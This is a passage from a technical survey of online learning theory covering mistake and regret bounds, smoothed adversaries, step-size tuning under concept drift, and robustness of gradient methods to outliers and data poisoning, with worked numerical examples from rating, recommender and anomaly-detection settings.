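If no classifier fits perfectly, Ben-David and colleagues prove that the best regret over T rounds lies between √(LT/8) and √(LT ln(T)/2), where L is the Littlestone dimension. The result requires the user to fix each label before seeing the learner's random guess. Otherwise, the upper bound can fail even with two classifiers. If one always answers 0 and the other always answers 1, a user who contradicts every guess causes T mistakes, while the better classifier makes at most T/2.

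The Littlestone dimension can be infinite only if the classifier uses infinitely precise numbers. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible classifiers, so a thermostat with 2³² possible cut-offs is at most 32 mistakes away from a perfect fit. But this limit grows with the model, reaching 32 million mistakes for a million 32-bit parameters.

### Why the convex bound doesn't help

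Gradient descent cannot train on the number of mistakes directly. A tiny shift of the cut-off usually changes no answer, so the gradient is zero. It trains on a convex stand-in instead, such as the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)),

where the label y is now 1 or −1. A wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is an upper limit on the number of mistakes. The convex regret bound therefore limits the mistakes to the best model's hinge loss plus DG√T.

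On the halving stream, this limit is useless. The thermostat's score is a(x − θ), where a is the weight on temperature. For zero hinge loss, a must be at least 1 divided by the distance from θ to the nearest example. That distance roughly halves at each step, so after 30 steps a must be about a billion. If the owner allows such weights, D is also about a billion, and DG√T far exceeds the number of examples. If the owner caps the weight at 100 and the right answers alternate, regret stays low because even the best allowed model does badly. Its total hinge loss is more than 20 after 30 examples and grows by nearly 1 with each further example.

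The perceptron, a classifier from 1958, runs into the same problem. It changes its parameters only after a mistake, by adding yx to w, which is a gradient step on the loss max(0, −y(w·x)). Suppose that no example is longer than R, and that some vector u of length 1 classifies every example correctly with margin γ, meaning that y(u·x) ≥ γ. Each mistake raises u·w by at least γ. It also raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because y(w·x) is not positive when the perceptron errs. Starting from w = 0, after M mistakes

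Mγ ≤ u·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M,

and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

Novikoff's 1962 proof of this bound doesn't require the examples to come from a fixed source, and the bound does not grow with T. But after 30 halvings the margin is about one billionth. With R around 1, the bound is then about 10¹⁸ mistakes, while a stream of 30 examples allows at most 30.

Other methods have mistake bounds that depend far less on the margin. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) cites a bound of order p·log(1/γ) for linear classifiers with p features. For the thermostat, guessing with the midpoint of the remaining interval achieves this bound, since each mistake at least halves the interval. The bound is then about 30 mistakes, and the halving user can force that many. With unlimited features, however, Ben-David and colleagues give 1/γ² as the margin version of the Littlestone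 dimension for examples of length at most 1, so the perceptron's bound is the best possible in that case.

### Users who cannot aim exactly

A real room never has exactly the temperature that its user wanted. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, let the user choose each x as before but add random noise, uniform on an interval of width γ. The user still chooses the labels freely. They proved that some learner then has expected regret of at most

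2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For 10,000 examples and noise of width 0.01, this is about 910. Shrinking the noise to a billionth raises it only to about 1,075. The halving user needs to hit the remaining interval every time, but nearly every attempt misses once that interval is much narrower than the noise.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended the rescue to every class with a finite VC dimension. They call a distribution σ-smooth if its density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density. With σ = 1, the examples are independent uniform draws. With σ = 0.01, the user can concentrate on any hundredth of the temperature scale but on nothing narrower. The user may pick a new σ-smooth distribution at every step after seeing everything so far. The regret is still at most of order

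√(dT ln(T/(dσ))),

apart from smaller terms, and there are classes for which no learner can do much better.

The proof shows that such a user's examples can be generated by picking each one from a large batch of uniform draws. For σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, batches of 2,000 are large enough for this to work at every step with a probability above 99.99%. All the user's examples are then among 20 million uniform draws, few of which fall in any one tiny interval. Neighbouring cut-offs on a fine grid therefore give almost every example the same label, so the learner only has to compete with a finite list of cut-offs.

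Unlike SGD, this learner keeps a weight for every classifier on the list and lowers the weights of those that err. With σ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the standard upper bound on the list's length is about 410,000 for VC dimension 1, which a computer can handle easily. For VC dimension 10, the bound is about 10⁵⁶, and a list that long would be impossible to store.

*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list with one call per step to an ordinary training routine, which finds the best classifier for a given dataset. The regret is at most of order √(dT ln(T)/σ). This dependence on 1/σ is exponentially worse, and the paper proves that learners of this type cannot avoid a penalty that grows as a power of 1/σ. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (Block and Simchowitz, 2022) gives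 an efficient algorithm with regret of order log(T/σ) for the special case where the classifiers are linear and one of them fits the stream perfectly.

One-pass SGD also benefits when the user is σ-smooth, though less. On any stream with examples of length at most 1, the perceptron makes at most √T/γ more mistakes than the total of max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/γ) for any u of length 1. If a σ-smooth user labels examples by a cut-off fixed in advance, the expected total is at most γT/σ, since few examples land close to the cut-off. Choosing γ to balance the two terms limits the expected number of mistakes to 2T^(3/4)/√σ. The expected error rate goes to zero as T grows, but with σ = 0.01 the bound is still 20% after 100 million examples.

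### What the learner has to know

The base distribution need not be uniform, but the methods with the best rates must be able to sample from it. Block and colleagues show that if the learner doesn't know the base distribution, a σ-smooth user can force a regret of T/2 when T ≤ 1/σ, because any stream of T examples is 1/T-smooth relative to the uniform distribution on those examples. Smoothness therefore restricts the user only if σ is well above 1/T. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) presents an algorithm for this harder setting, with regret of order √(dT/σ) up to logarithmic factors, and proves that this rate is nearly optimal. A November 2026 paper, *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, covers learners that forecast probabilities, such as click predictors.

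Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, found the exact condition under which limiting the user's choice of distributions makes every class with finite VC dimension learnable. Some single base distribution must exist such that any region with little probability under it also has little probability, though not necessarily in proportion, under every distribution the user may choose. If the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions that the user can hit, each with at least some fixed probability ε. The user can then order these regions and hide a cut-off among them by repeated halving.

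A user can break the condition by choosing only a small fraction of the examples exactly. Suppose the thermostat's user picks an exact temperature once in 100 steps and a random one otherwise. By repeatedly halving an interval so small that the random temperatures almost never fall in it, this user can keep the learner wrong on about one example in 200, however long training lasts. The error rate is at least proportional to how often the user can choose exactly, which also matters for attackers who write only part of a stream.

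Two recent approaches drop smoothness. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) assumes that the learner has an approximate simulator of the process that generates the examples. Examples can then depend strongly on each other, but an adversary generally can't choose the labels. Montasser and colleagues make no assumption about users but weaken the benchmark, comparing the learner with the best classifier, judged on whether it stays right when each example is moved by up to γ. For cut-offs, with 10,000 examples and a γ of one billionth, the learner makes at most about 460 more mistakes than this benchmark. If the user keeps halving, the benchmark classifier starts to fail too.

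### Are real users smooth?

Whether the condition holds depends on what users control. Someone heating a room cannot set its temperature to nine decimal places, and the bound of Rakhlin and colleagues holds with even very slight noise. But a user typing a message controls every character and can send the same text twice. If a user can send any one of a million texts with certainty, the base distribution must give each text a probability of at least σ, so σ is at most one in a million. Abernethy and colleagues name spam detection and network security as areas where worst-case analysis is realistic. Senders in these areas have a reason to search for a filter's boundary.

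The owner cannot answer the question from logs, because every log of T examples is consistent with σ = 1/T. The owner could instead add noise to the inputs before passing them to the model, which makes every user smooth. For Gaussian noise, Montasser and colleagues describe a guarantee that compares the learner with the best classifier on the noisy inputs. But against a user who keeps halving with coin tosses, even that classifier is soon wrong about half the time, so the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong about as often.

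## Recommenders whose users change their interests

Most people who use a recommender system aren't trying to make it fail, but what they watch, buy and click on changes from month to month as their interests change. Engineers call this concept drift. It violates the fixed-source assumption less severely than the halving user does, because every example is still a sample from the current population. One-pass SGD can track such a population with bounded error, but the error doesn't shrink to zero, and the bound requires a step size that stops shrinking.

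### Online and batch training at ByteDance

Monolith, a recommender system from ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, trains in two stages (Liu, Zou et al., 2022). The model first makes one pass through stored historical data. After deployment, it keeps learning from live traffic while separate servers use a copy of its parameters to respond to users. The system refreshes the part of the copy that describes individual users and items about every minute, and the rest of the network once a day.

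Liu and colleagues measured how much fresh parameters help, using a public dataset with seven days of ad clicks in chronological order. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The online version predicted the clicks in each piece and then trained on it, while the batch version was not updated after day five. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one.

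| Time between updates | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

With half-hourly updates, the model ranks a pair wrongly 20.20% of the time instead of 20.57%, a relative improvement of 1.8%. Google's click-prediction team regarded 1% as large.

Part of the gain over batch training would appear even with a fixed source, because the online model has seen up to two more days of data. The comparison between update intervals is better evidence of drift, because a model five hours behind has missed only about 4% of the data, which would hardly matter if users stayed the same.

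Liu and colleagues also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, in which online training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% over a batch model on each of seven days. They don't report the AUC values themselves or the age of the batch model, so it's unclear how much of this gain retraining the batch model every night would have achieved.

### A running mean falls further and further behind

Monolith is a neural network, and the theory of drift is clearest for convex losses, so we return to the rating website. A steady drift would soon reach the end of a scale from −1 to 1, so in this section the ratings and the estimate can be any numbers. Suppose the mean opinion rises by Δ = 0.01 with every rating, and individual ratings scatter around it with standard deviation σ = 1. After 100 ratings, the mean has moved by one standard deviation.

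With a fixed source, the best step size for this loss was 1/t, which makes the estimate the mean of all ratings so far. This is a bad choice under drift, because after t ratings, those in the mean are on average t/2 ratings old, so the estimate lags behind current opinion by about Δt/2. Steps of 1/√t, the usual choice for general convex losses, reduce the lag to about Δ√t, which still grows with t.

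| Ratings received | Squared error, step 1/t | Squared error, step 1/√t | Squared error, constant step 0.058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

A constant step size η works when users' interests change because it gives older ratings less weight. Each new rating gets weight η and multiplies the weight of every older one by 1 − η. At η = 0.058, a rating loses half its weight after about 12 more ratings.

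Discounting old ratings wastes data when users' interests don't change. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, with a fixed data source, SGD with a constant step size η forgets its starting point exponentially fast but keeps fluctuating by an amount of order √η. For the ratings without drift, η = 0.058 would leave a squared error of 0.03 no matter how many ratings arrive, while the running mean's squared error falls to 0.0001 after 10,000 ratings.

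Shrinking steps can still be right for a stream that isn't i.i.d. *Learning from Time-dependent Streaming Data with Online Stochastic Algorithms* (Godichon-Baggioni, Werge and Wintenberger, 2022) studies streams where examples depend on earlier ones and the gradients may be biased, but the best model is fixed. SGD with shrinking steps can then converge if the dependence and the bias fade, for instance because each step averages over a growing batch of examples. So dependence alone is no reason to keep the steps large, but the owner does need large steps when the best model itself moves.

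### Balancing noise against lag

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) shows how large the constant step should be for any smooth, λ-strongly convex loss. Let wₜ* be the best model for the users at step t, let Δ² be an upper bound on its expected squared movement per step, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the gradient. Each step changes the squared distance between wₜ and wₜ* in three ways.

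1. The gradient pulls the model towards the target, which multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − λη.
2. The randomness of the example adds a term of order η²σ².
3. The target moves. This adds a term of order Δ²/(λη), because a move costs more when the model is already behind.

Repeated over many steps, the first effect wears off the starting error and turns the two additions into geometric series, whose sums are the additions divided by λη. Up to constants, what remains is

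ησ²/λ + (Δ/(λη))².

The first term is noise, which grows with the step size. The second is lag, which shrinks with it. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

η = (2Δ²/(λσ²))^(1/3).

For the ratings, λ = 1, so the best step size is the cube root of 0.0002, about 0.058. The noise term is then 0.058 and the lag term is 0.029, for a total of 0.088.

That total is correct only up to constants. The bound Cutler and colleagues prove has an extra factor of 2, which makes it 0.175. For squared loss, we can calculate the error exactly. The estimate lags by Δ/η = 0.17 and its variance is ησ²/(2 − η) = 0.030, so the squared error settles at 0.059, the value in the table above. A slightly larger step size, 0.072, minimizes the error at 0.057. With either step size, longer training does not reduce the error further.

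An owner rarely knows Δ, so it is safer to set the step size too large than too small. A step size ten times too small raises the squared error to about 3, while one ten times too large raises it to about 0.4, because the error from lag grows with the square of 1/η and the error from noise grows only in proportion to η. When opinion moves very fast, the formula gives a step size above 1/(2L), the largest the proof allows, where L is the largest curvature. For the ratings, this happens when the drift per rating exceeds a quarter of σ, and the owner should then use the largest step allowed.

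More traffic still reduces the error, but by less than with a fixed source. If opinion changes at the same speed per day and the site gets 1,000 times as many ratings, then Δ, the change per rating, falls by a factor of 1,000. The squared error at the best step size is proportional to Δ^(2/3), so it falls by a factor of 100. With a fixed source, the squared error of the running mean would fall by a factor of 1,000.

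With the smaller step size, a model that starts far from the target takes much longer to reach it. Cutler and colleagues therefore begin with the largest allowed step and repeatedly move it halfway towards the best one. They also prove a bound for a single run. It has somewhat larger constants, and the version that holds with 95% probability multiplies the noise and lag terms by a further factor of 4.

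All of this describes the model being trained, but users see a copy of it. If the copy is k ratings old, its lag grows by kΔ. In the example, a copy refreshed every 100 ratings is about 50 ratings old on average, which raises the average lag from 0.17 to about 0.67. Refreshing the copy at intervals much shorter than the model's memory brings little further benefit. The Monolith results fit this pattern. Shortening the refresh interval from five hours to one raised the AUC by 0.12 points, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes raised it by only 0.02. Late feedback has the same effect as an old copy, but more frequent refreshes can't make up for it. Liu and colleagues mention users who buy an item days after seeing it.

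### Regret against a moving benchmark

The regret in the earlier sections compared the learner with one fixed model, which is a weak opponent when users change. Dynamic regret compares it with the best model for each step:

Dynamic regret = Σ Fₜ(wₜ) − Σ min_w Fₜ(w),

where Fₜ is again the expected loss on the users of step t. On the earlier stream that switches from 1 to −1 halfway, the learner's total loss was about 126 and its ordinary regret was far below zero. A benchmark that switches along with the users has no loss at all, so the dynamic regret is also about 126.

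No learner can keep dynamic regret low on every stream, because past users may be no help in predicting future ones. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, therefore limit the total change. At each step, they take the largest difference between Fₜ and Fₜ₋₁ at any allowed model, and they require the sum of these differences over all steps to be at most B, the variation budget. A few large changes can use up the same budget as many small ones.

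Their main algorithm is ordinary gradient descent that starts afresh every n steps. Within one such block, the regret bound from the first section applies, so the learner does nearly as well as the block's best fixed model. That fixed model is in turn nearly as good as the moving benchmark, because users change little within a short block. For the original rating scale from −1 to 1, with D = G = 2, adding up the blocks gives approximately

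dynamic regret ≤ (T/n)·4√n + 2nB.

The first term grows as blocks get shorter, since the learner starts over more often, while the second grows as they get longer. The best length is n = (T/B)^(2/3), which gives a bound of order B^(1/3)T^(2/3). With B = 1 and 10,000 ratings, each block has about 464 ratings, and the bound on dynamic regret is about 2,800, or 0.28 per rating. With a million ratings, the bound falls to 0.06 per rating.

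Besbes and colleagues proved that no learner with noisy gradients can get a better order in the worst case. For strongly convex losses the best order is √(BT), though the bound for restarted gradient descent has an extra logarithmic factor. With a fixed source, the rates are √T for convex losses and ln T for strongly convex ones, so both rates are worse when the source changes, even if the budget is constant.

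Besbes and colleagues show that, for general convex losses, gradient descent can achieve the same order without restarting if it uses a constant step size proportional to (B/T)^(1/3). They warn that the classical steps 1/t and 1/√t can do badly. This warning is also relevant to Google's click predictor, whose step size for each feature shrinks as evidence about that feature accumulates. If people's response to a common feature keeps changing, the model will adjust more slowly than it would for a rarer feature, because it has more data on the common one.

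If the budget grows in proportion to T, every learner has dynamic regret proportional to T. This happens when a user's opinion moves by 0.01 with every rating (back and forth if the scale is bounded), which is why the error in the previous example had to level off above zero. The averages improve over time only if users change more and more slowly, or only occasionally.

The owner has to know the budget B to choose the block length or the step size, though a moderate error is tolerable. In one case that Besbes and colleagues work out, the owner plans for a constant budget while the true one grows like T^(1/4), and the regret is still of order T^(11/12), slightly better than proportional to T. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives an algorithm that does not need B as an input and achieves regret of order B^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic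 factors.

### Momentum and Adam under drift

Few engineers train large models with plain SGD. Many add momentum, which keeps a running velocity v and moves the model by it:

v ← βv − ηg, then w ← w + v.

A common choice is β = 0.9, which makes each gradient affect the updates for about ten steps and smooths out noise. When the target drifts, though, old gradients point toward where it used to be.

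Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, derive the same kind of error bound for momentum as for plain SGD. At the same η, momentum increases the noise term by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.9. The proof also requires a step size of at most λ(1 − β)²/(4L²), and smaller steps increase the lag. They then prove a lower bound for learners with momentum and similarly small steps. When the change is spread evenly over time, dynamic regret on the hardest streams grows by a factor of (1 − β)^(−2/3), which is about 4.6 for β = 0.9 and 22 for β = 0.99. After a sudden change, such a learner lags for on the order of L/(λ(1 − β)) steps, however well the owner tunes it.

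A stream of steadily drifting ratings is not one of these hard streams. With squared loss, a momentum learner lags by (1 − β)Δ/η, the same lag as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β), and has nearly the same noise. An owner who sets η = 0.0058 and β = 0.9 therefore gets about the same error as with plain SGD at 0.058. But the proof limits the step size to 0.0025 here, and at that value the lag would be 0.4, so the harm on this stream comes from the limit rather than from momentum itself.

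In experiments by Sahu and colleagues, however, the performance of SGD with momentum worsened more than that of plain SGD as drift increased. They tested both on drifting versions of linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. They suggest resetting the velocity to zero when new gradients keep pointing against it, but leave open whether this provably helps.

Adam, the default method for training large neural networks, uses momentum and divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam with plain SGD on four problems with a drifting target, including a small neural network and a matrix factorisation, which many recommenders use. SGD tracked the target better when drift dominated, and Adam did better when noise dominated.

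Their theory also suggests that Adam has the higher error, but it is weaker evidence because it compares only upper limits on the two methods' errors, and a higher limit doesn't prove a higher error. The theory does suggest why engineers have found that a larger constant in the denominator stabilises Adam when the task changes. A larger constant dampens swings in the individual step sizes but slows adaptation.

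### Twelve identical ratings

A model that adapts quickly to its users also adapts quickly to a few of them. Suppose 12 ratings with the same value arrive in a row. They might come from a group of friends, a faulty script or someone with bad intentions. Each rating closes a fraction η of the gap between the estimate and that value, so after 12 of them the estimate has covered

1 − (1 − η)¹²

of the distance. At η = 0.058 this is 51%, so a dozen ratings pull the estimate about halfway. At a step size of 1/10,000, which the running mean reaches after 10,000 ratings, the same dozen moves the estimate by 0.12%.

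The fast learner also recovers sooner. About 12 honest ratings halve its displacement, while the running mean needs another 10,000. But excess risk grows with the square of the displacement, so the fast learner's larger error does more harm even though it is shorter. If the 12 dishonest ratings lie 1 above an otherwise stable opinion, they add about 1.2 to the fast learner's excess risk, summed over all later visitors, and about 0.004 to the running mean's, summed over the next 10,000.

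The speed of the drift determines the best step size, and the step size determines how large a burst is needed, so the owner can't choose the two properties separately. The errors in this table are sums of the noise and lag terms, so they are accurate up to constant factors.

| Drift per rating | Best step size | Squared error | Identical ratings that move the estimate halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
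| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.088 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 55 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 255 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00058 | 0.00088 | 1,185 |

The last row also describes the first site if it had 1,000 times the traffic. Moving its estimate halfway would then take about 100 times as many ratings as the original dozen, but only a tenth of the share of a day's traffic. So a larger site can follow its users more accurately and still have its estimate moved by a smaller share of its traffic.

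None of the tracking bounds cover such a burst, since they assume that each example is a fresh draw from the current population. The learner also cannot recognise a burst from the ratings alone, because a real jump in opinion to a new value that everyone shared would produce the same first 12 ratings. The owner chose a large step size so that the model would follow such a jump.

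## Attackers who write or reorder part of the stream

None of the tracking bounds cover a burst of identical ratings. More is known about an attacker who writes only a limited share of the whole stream. This share is called the contamination share, ε.

Suppose honest visitors to the rating website have a mean opinion of 0, and an attacker writes 1% of the ratings, all of them 1. The running mean then settles at 0.01, and its excess risk for honest visitors is 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. With 10,000 ratings, the random scatter of honest opinions can add about the same amount. With a million ratings, the scatter adds a hundredth of that, but the attacker's contribution stays the same.

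The damage is this small partly because the website accepts no rating above 1. If visitors could enter any number, the same 1% could enter 100 and shift the estimate by 1. The curvature of the squared loss also limits the damage. Without either feature, the guarantees are much weaker.

### Regret on the honest examples

Ordinary regret is a poor measure here, because it gives the learner credit for predicting the attacker's ratings. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, count only the honest examples:

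Robust regret = Σ over honest t of (ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u)).

The learner has to keep this low without knowing which examples are honest. Suppose at most k of the T examples are false.

Plain gradient descent already does well if every gradient, honest or false, has length at most G. Its ordinary regret is at most DG√T. On each of the k false examples, its loss is at most DG lower than the comparator u's, so leaving those examples out raises the regret by at most DGk. With DG = 4 and 10,000 ratings, 100 of them false, the robust regret is at most 800, or 0.08 per rating.

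This argument fails if false examples can have gradients of any length. Many practical methods shrink their step size based on past gradients, for instance to D/√(2Σ‖gₛ‖²). Suppose a faulty form accepts one rating of one million. The estimate jumps to 1, the end of its allowed range, and the step size falls to about 0.0000014. After another 10,000 honest ratings with mean 0, the estimate is still about 0.99.

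Van Erven and colleagues put a filter in front of the learner.

1. Keep a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths so far, starting with zeros.
2. When an example arrives, compute its gradient. If it is longer than the smallest entry on the list, replace that entry with the new length.
3. Skip the example if its gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry now on the list. Otherwise, train on it as usual.

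At most k examples are false, so once the list is full, at least one of its entries comes from an honest example. The smallest entry is therefore at most G, where G is now the greatest length of an honest gradient, so no gradient longer than 2G reaches the model.

The filter lets through at most k false examples, and each adds at most 2DG to the robust regret. It also skips some honest examples. Each skipped gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry on the list, and its length is added to the list, so the smallest entry at least doubles with every k + 1 skips. At most k + 1 skipped honest gradients can therefore have lengths between G/2 and G, at most k + 1 between G/4 and G/2, and so on. Their lengths add up to at most 2G(k + 1), so skipping them adds at most 2DG(k + 1) to the robust regret.

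Together, the mistakes cost at most 4DG(k + 1). With gradient descent as the learner, van Erven and colleagues obtain

robust regret ≤ 2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

For 10,000 ratings, the bound is about 820 with no false examples and about 2,500 with 100 of them. It has roughly tripled, but it is still of order √T as long as k grows no faster than √T. As the stream gets longer, √T false examples become a smaller share of it, falling from 1% of 10,000 ratings to 0.1% of a million. For strongly convex losses, where regret normally grows like ln T, the bound keeps its order with only about ln T false examples, which is 9 in 10,000 or 14 in a million.

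### Why the overhead grows with k

No learner can avoid an overhead proportional to k. The proof by van Erven and colleagues again uses coin tosses. The loss is w for heads and −w for tails, where w lies between −1 and 1. After the stream ends, the adversary tosses one more coin to decide whether to declare all the heads or all the tails among the first k tosses false.

The learner's expected loss on the remaining tosses is zero, because it could not know which side would count. The best comparator is an endpoint of the interval and gains 1 on each of the roughly k/2 tosses that remain from the first k. The expected robust regret is therefore at least k/2. The tosses are independent draws from one source, so the overhead remains even with a fixed source. A similar construction, in which the source changes after the first k steps, gives a lower bound of the same order for strongly convex losses.

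A constant share of outliers is tolerable if the gradients are drawn independently from one distribution and an outlier is any gradient whose length exceeds a certain quantile. For that case, van Erven and colleagues give a second filter whose overhead is of order √(T ln T). This filter suits sensor glitches better than attacks, because attackers can keep their examples to an ordinary size.

The first filter also needs to know k. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, remove this requirement for strongly convex losses by training on a transformed loss,

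−a·ln(e^(−ℓ/a) + b),

where a and b are positive constants. Its gradient is the original gradient multiplied by e^(−ℓ/a)/(e^(−ℓ/a) + b), which approaches zero as the loss grows. With a = b = 1 and ratings on an unlimited scale, a rating that lies 1 away from the estimate gets a weight of 0.38, and one that lies 5 away gets a weight of 0.000004. The model would also ignore honest visitors whose opinions had suddenly jumped by 5.

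The overhead is still of order k. Barik and colleagues compare the learner with a moving benchmark, and their bound for a bounded set of models is of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance between the best models for successive examples. The bound is useful when successive honest examples nearly agree. If honest ratings scatter, the best model for each rating is the rating itself, so V and the bound both grow in proportion to T, which makes the bound weak.

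### From robust regret to excess risk

Suppose a hidden coin decides for each example whether it is honest, with probability 1 − ε, or false. Honest examples are independent draws from the owner's population, and false ones come from some other distribution. If we count the loss on every false example as zero, the expected loss of a model w is (1 − ε)F(w), where F is the risk for honest users. The usual online-to-batch conversion then gives

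E[F(w̄)] − F(u) ≤ E[robust regret]/((1 − ε)T).

Van Erven and colleagues combine this with their filter, setting k slightly above εT. For ε up to one half, the averaged model's excess risk is at most

12DGε + terms that vanish as T grows,

with any chosen probability below 1. For the ratings with 1% contamination, the first term is 0.48. At 10,000 ratings and 95% probability, the other terms add another 1.26, and the total of 1.74 is close to 2, the largest excess risk possible. With a million ratings, the total is about 0.6.

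The constant 12 comes partly from handling gradients of any length, but some term of order DGε is unavoidable. Van Erven and colleagues show this with the loss z·w, where w lies between −D/2 and D/2. In the stream, z is G with probability ε, −G with probability ε, and 0 otherwise. This stream looks the same whether the attacker wrote the G values or the −G values.

- The examples with G are false. Honest examples then have a negative mean, and the best model is D/2.
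- The examples with −G are false, and the best model is −D/2.

Both explanations produce exactly the same stream, so no amount of data can tell them apart. A model that is good under one is bad under the other. The two excess risks add up to DGε/(1 − ε), whatever the learner chooses, so at least one of them is DGε/(2(1 − ε)) or more. (The paper puts this minimum at DGε, but a learner that always answers 0 does better than that.)

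The attacker is so effective here because honest examples barely favour either end. Their average gradient has length Gε/(1 − ε), and the attacker can cancel it completely. With squared loss, the honest gradient grows as the estimate moves away from the honest mean, and the attack stalls where the two forces balance. At that point, the average honest gradient is at most εG/(1 − ε), where G now limits the false gradients. For a λ-strongly convex loss, the excess risk is then at most

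ε²G²/(2λ(1 − ε)²).

In the running example, the false gradient at the balance point is 0.99 and λ = 1, which gives exactly 0.00005. So with curvature, the term is proportional to ε² instead of ε. This does not contradict the lower bound for strongly convex losses, because the proof of that bound assumes the honest source can change during the stream.

### An attacker who sees the current model

Like the ordinary regret bound, the bound on robust regret holds even if the attacker inspects the model before writing each example and honest users react to the model too. Converting a regret bound into a bound on excess risk still requires fresh examples from the owner's population.

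Van Erven and colleagues state their risk bound for false examples from a fixed distribution, but the bound on expected risk needs only two conditions at each step. The honest example must be a fresh draw given everything that happened before, and the hidden coin that decides whether a false example replaces it must be independent of that draw. The attacker can therefore adapt every false example to the current model. An attacker who can read honest ratings and choose which to replace can do more damage. If honest ratings are 1 and −1 in equal numbers, changing 1% of all ratings from −1 to 1 shifts the mean by 0.02. Changing a random 1% to 1 would shift it by half as much, so choosing which ratings to replace quadruples the excess risk.

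Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out exactly how far an attacker with this knowledge can move one particular model. Their detector protects a web server. It represents each request as a vector, keeps a centre c of past requests, and raises an alarm if a request lies farther than r from c. After accepting a request x, it updates the centre:

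c ← c + (x − c)/n.

This is an SGD step on the squared distance with step size 1/n. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that lies outside the sphere. The best strategy is to send requests just inside the sphere, in the direction of the malicious one. Each request moves the centre by r/n, so the next can lie a little farther out.

If the attacker writes all the traffic, the number of requests needed depends heavily on whether n stays fixed or grows like the count in a running mean. The table starts from n = 1,000.

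| Distance to move the centre | Requests needed, n fixed | Requests needed, n growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,100 |
| 10 radii | 10,000 | about 22 million |

When n grows, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the distance, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic.

If the attacker writes only a share ε, honest requests pull the centre back. Each false request pushes it outward by r/n, and once the centre has moved by d, each honest request pulls it back by d/n on average. The two effects balance at

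d = r·ε/(1 − ε).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by one radius takes half of all traffic. Seeing the current model helps the attacker very little, since always sending the same point, one radius from the original centre, would still move the centre by 0.05 radii.

This limit holds only if honest requests are independent draws around the original centre and the detector accepts all of them. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the sphere, so the detector rejects them and they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore assume that the operator restores a saved model whenever false alarms exceed a share α. With ε = 5% and α = 1%, the limit rises only to 0.063 radii. The assumption that honest requests keep coming from the same distribution is harder to defend.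 The owner fixes n because traffic changes, and when it does, honest requests no longer pull the centre towards its original position.

Kloft and Laskov also attacked a detector trained on real web traffic. They used 2,950 normal requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes, with the attacks generated by a standard security-testing tool. The detector stored 250 requests, and each new arrival replaced the stored request closest to it. They expected this rule to be harder to exploit, but an attacker with full control of the traffic still moved the centre at a steady pace, about half as fast as the formula for fixed n predicts. For one attack from each class, the attacker needed at most about 88 false requests, or 35% of the number stored, to make the detector accept it.

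### Choosing the moment

The average of many models protects against bursts better than the last model does. Suppose the honest mean is 0 and an attacker sends 100 ratings of 1 at the end of a stream of 10,000. An estimate with step size 0.01 moves to about 0.63, while the average of all the estimates moves by only about 0.004. With a running mean, the timing of the burst doesn't affect the final estimate.

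*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) tested how much timing matters for classifiers. The experiments trained logistic regression on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam emails. The attacker knew the entire stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples, keeping every feature between −1 and 1. To find the best alterations, the attacker calculated how a small change to each example would affect all later training steps.

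The attacker aimed either to make the final model inaccurate or to do damage throughout the stream. The best positions in the stream to attack depended on this aim and on how fast the learner's steps shrank.

| Step size | Attack on the final model | Attack on all models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Proportional to 1/√t | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
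| Proportional to 1/t | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

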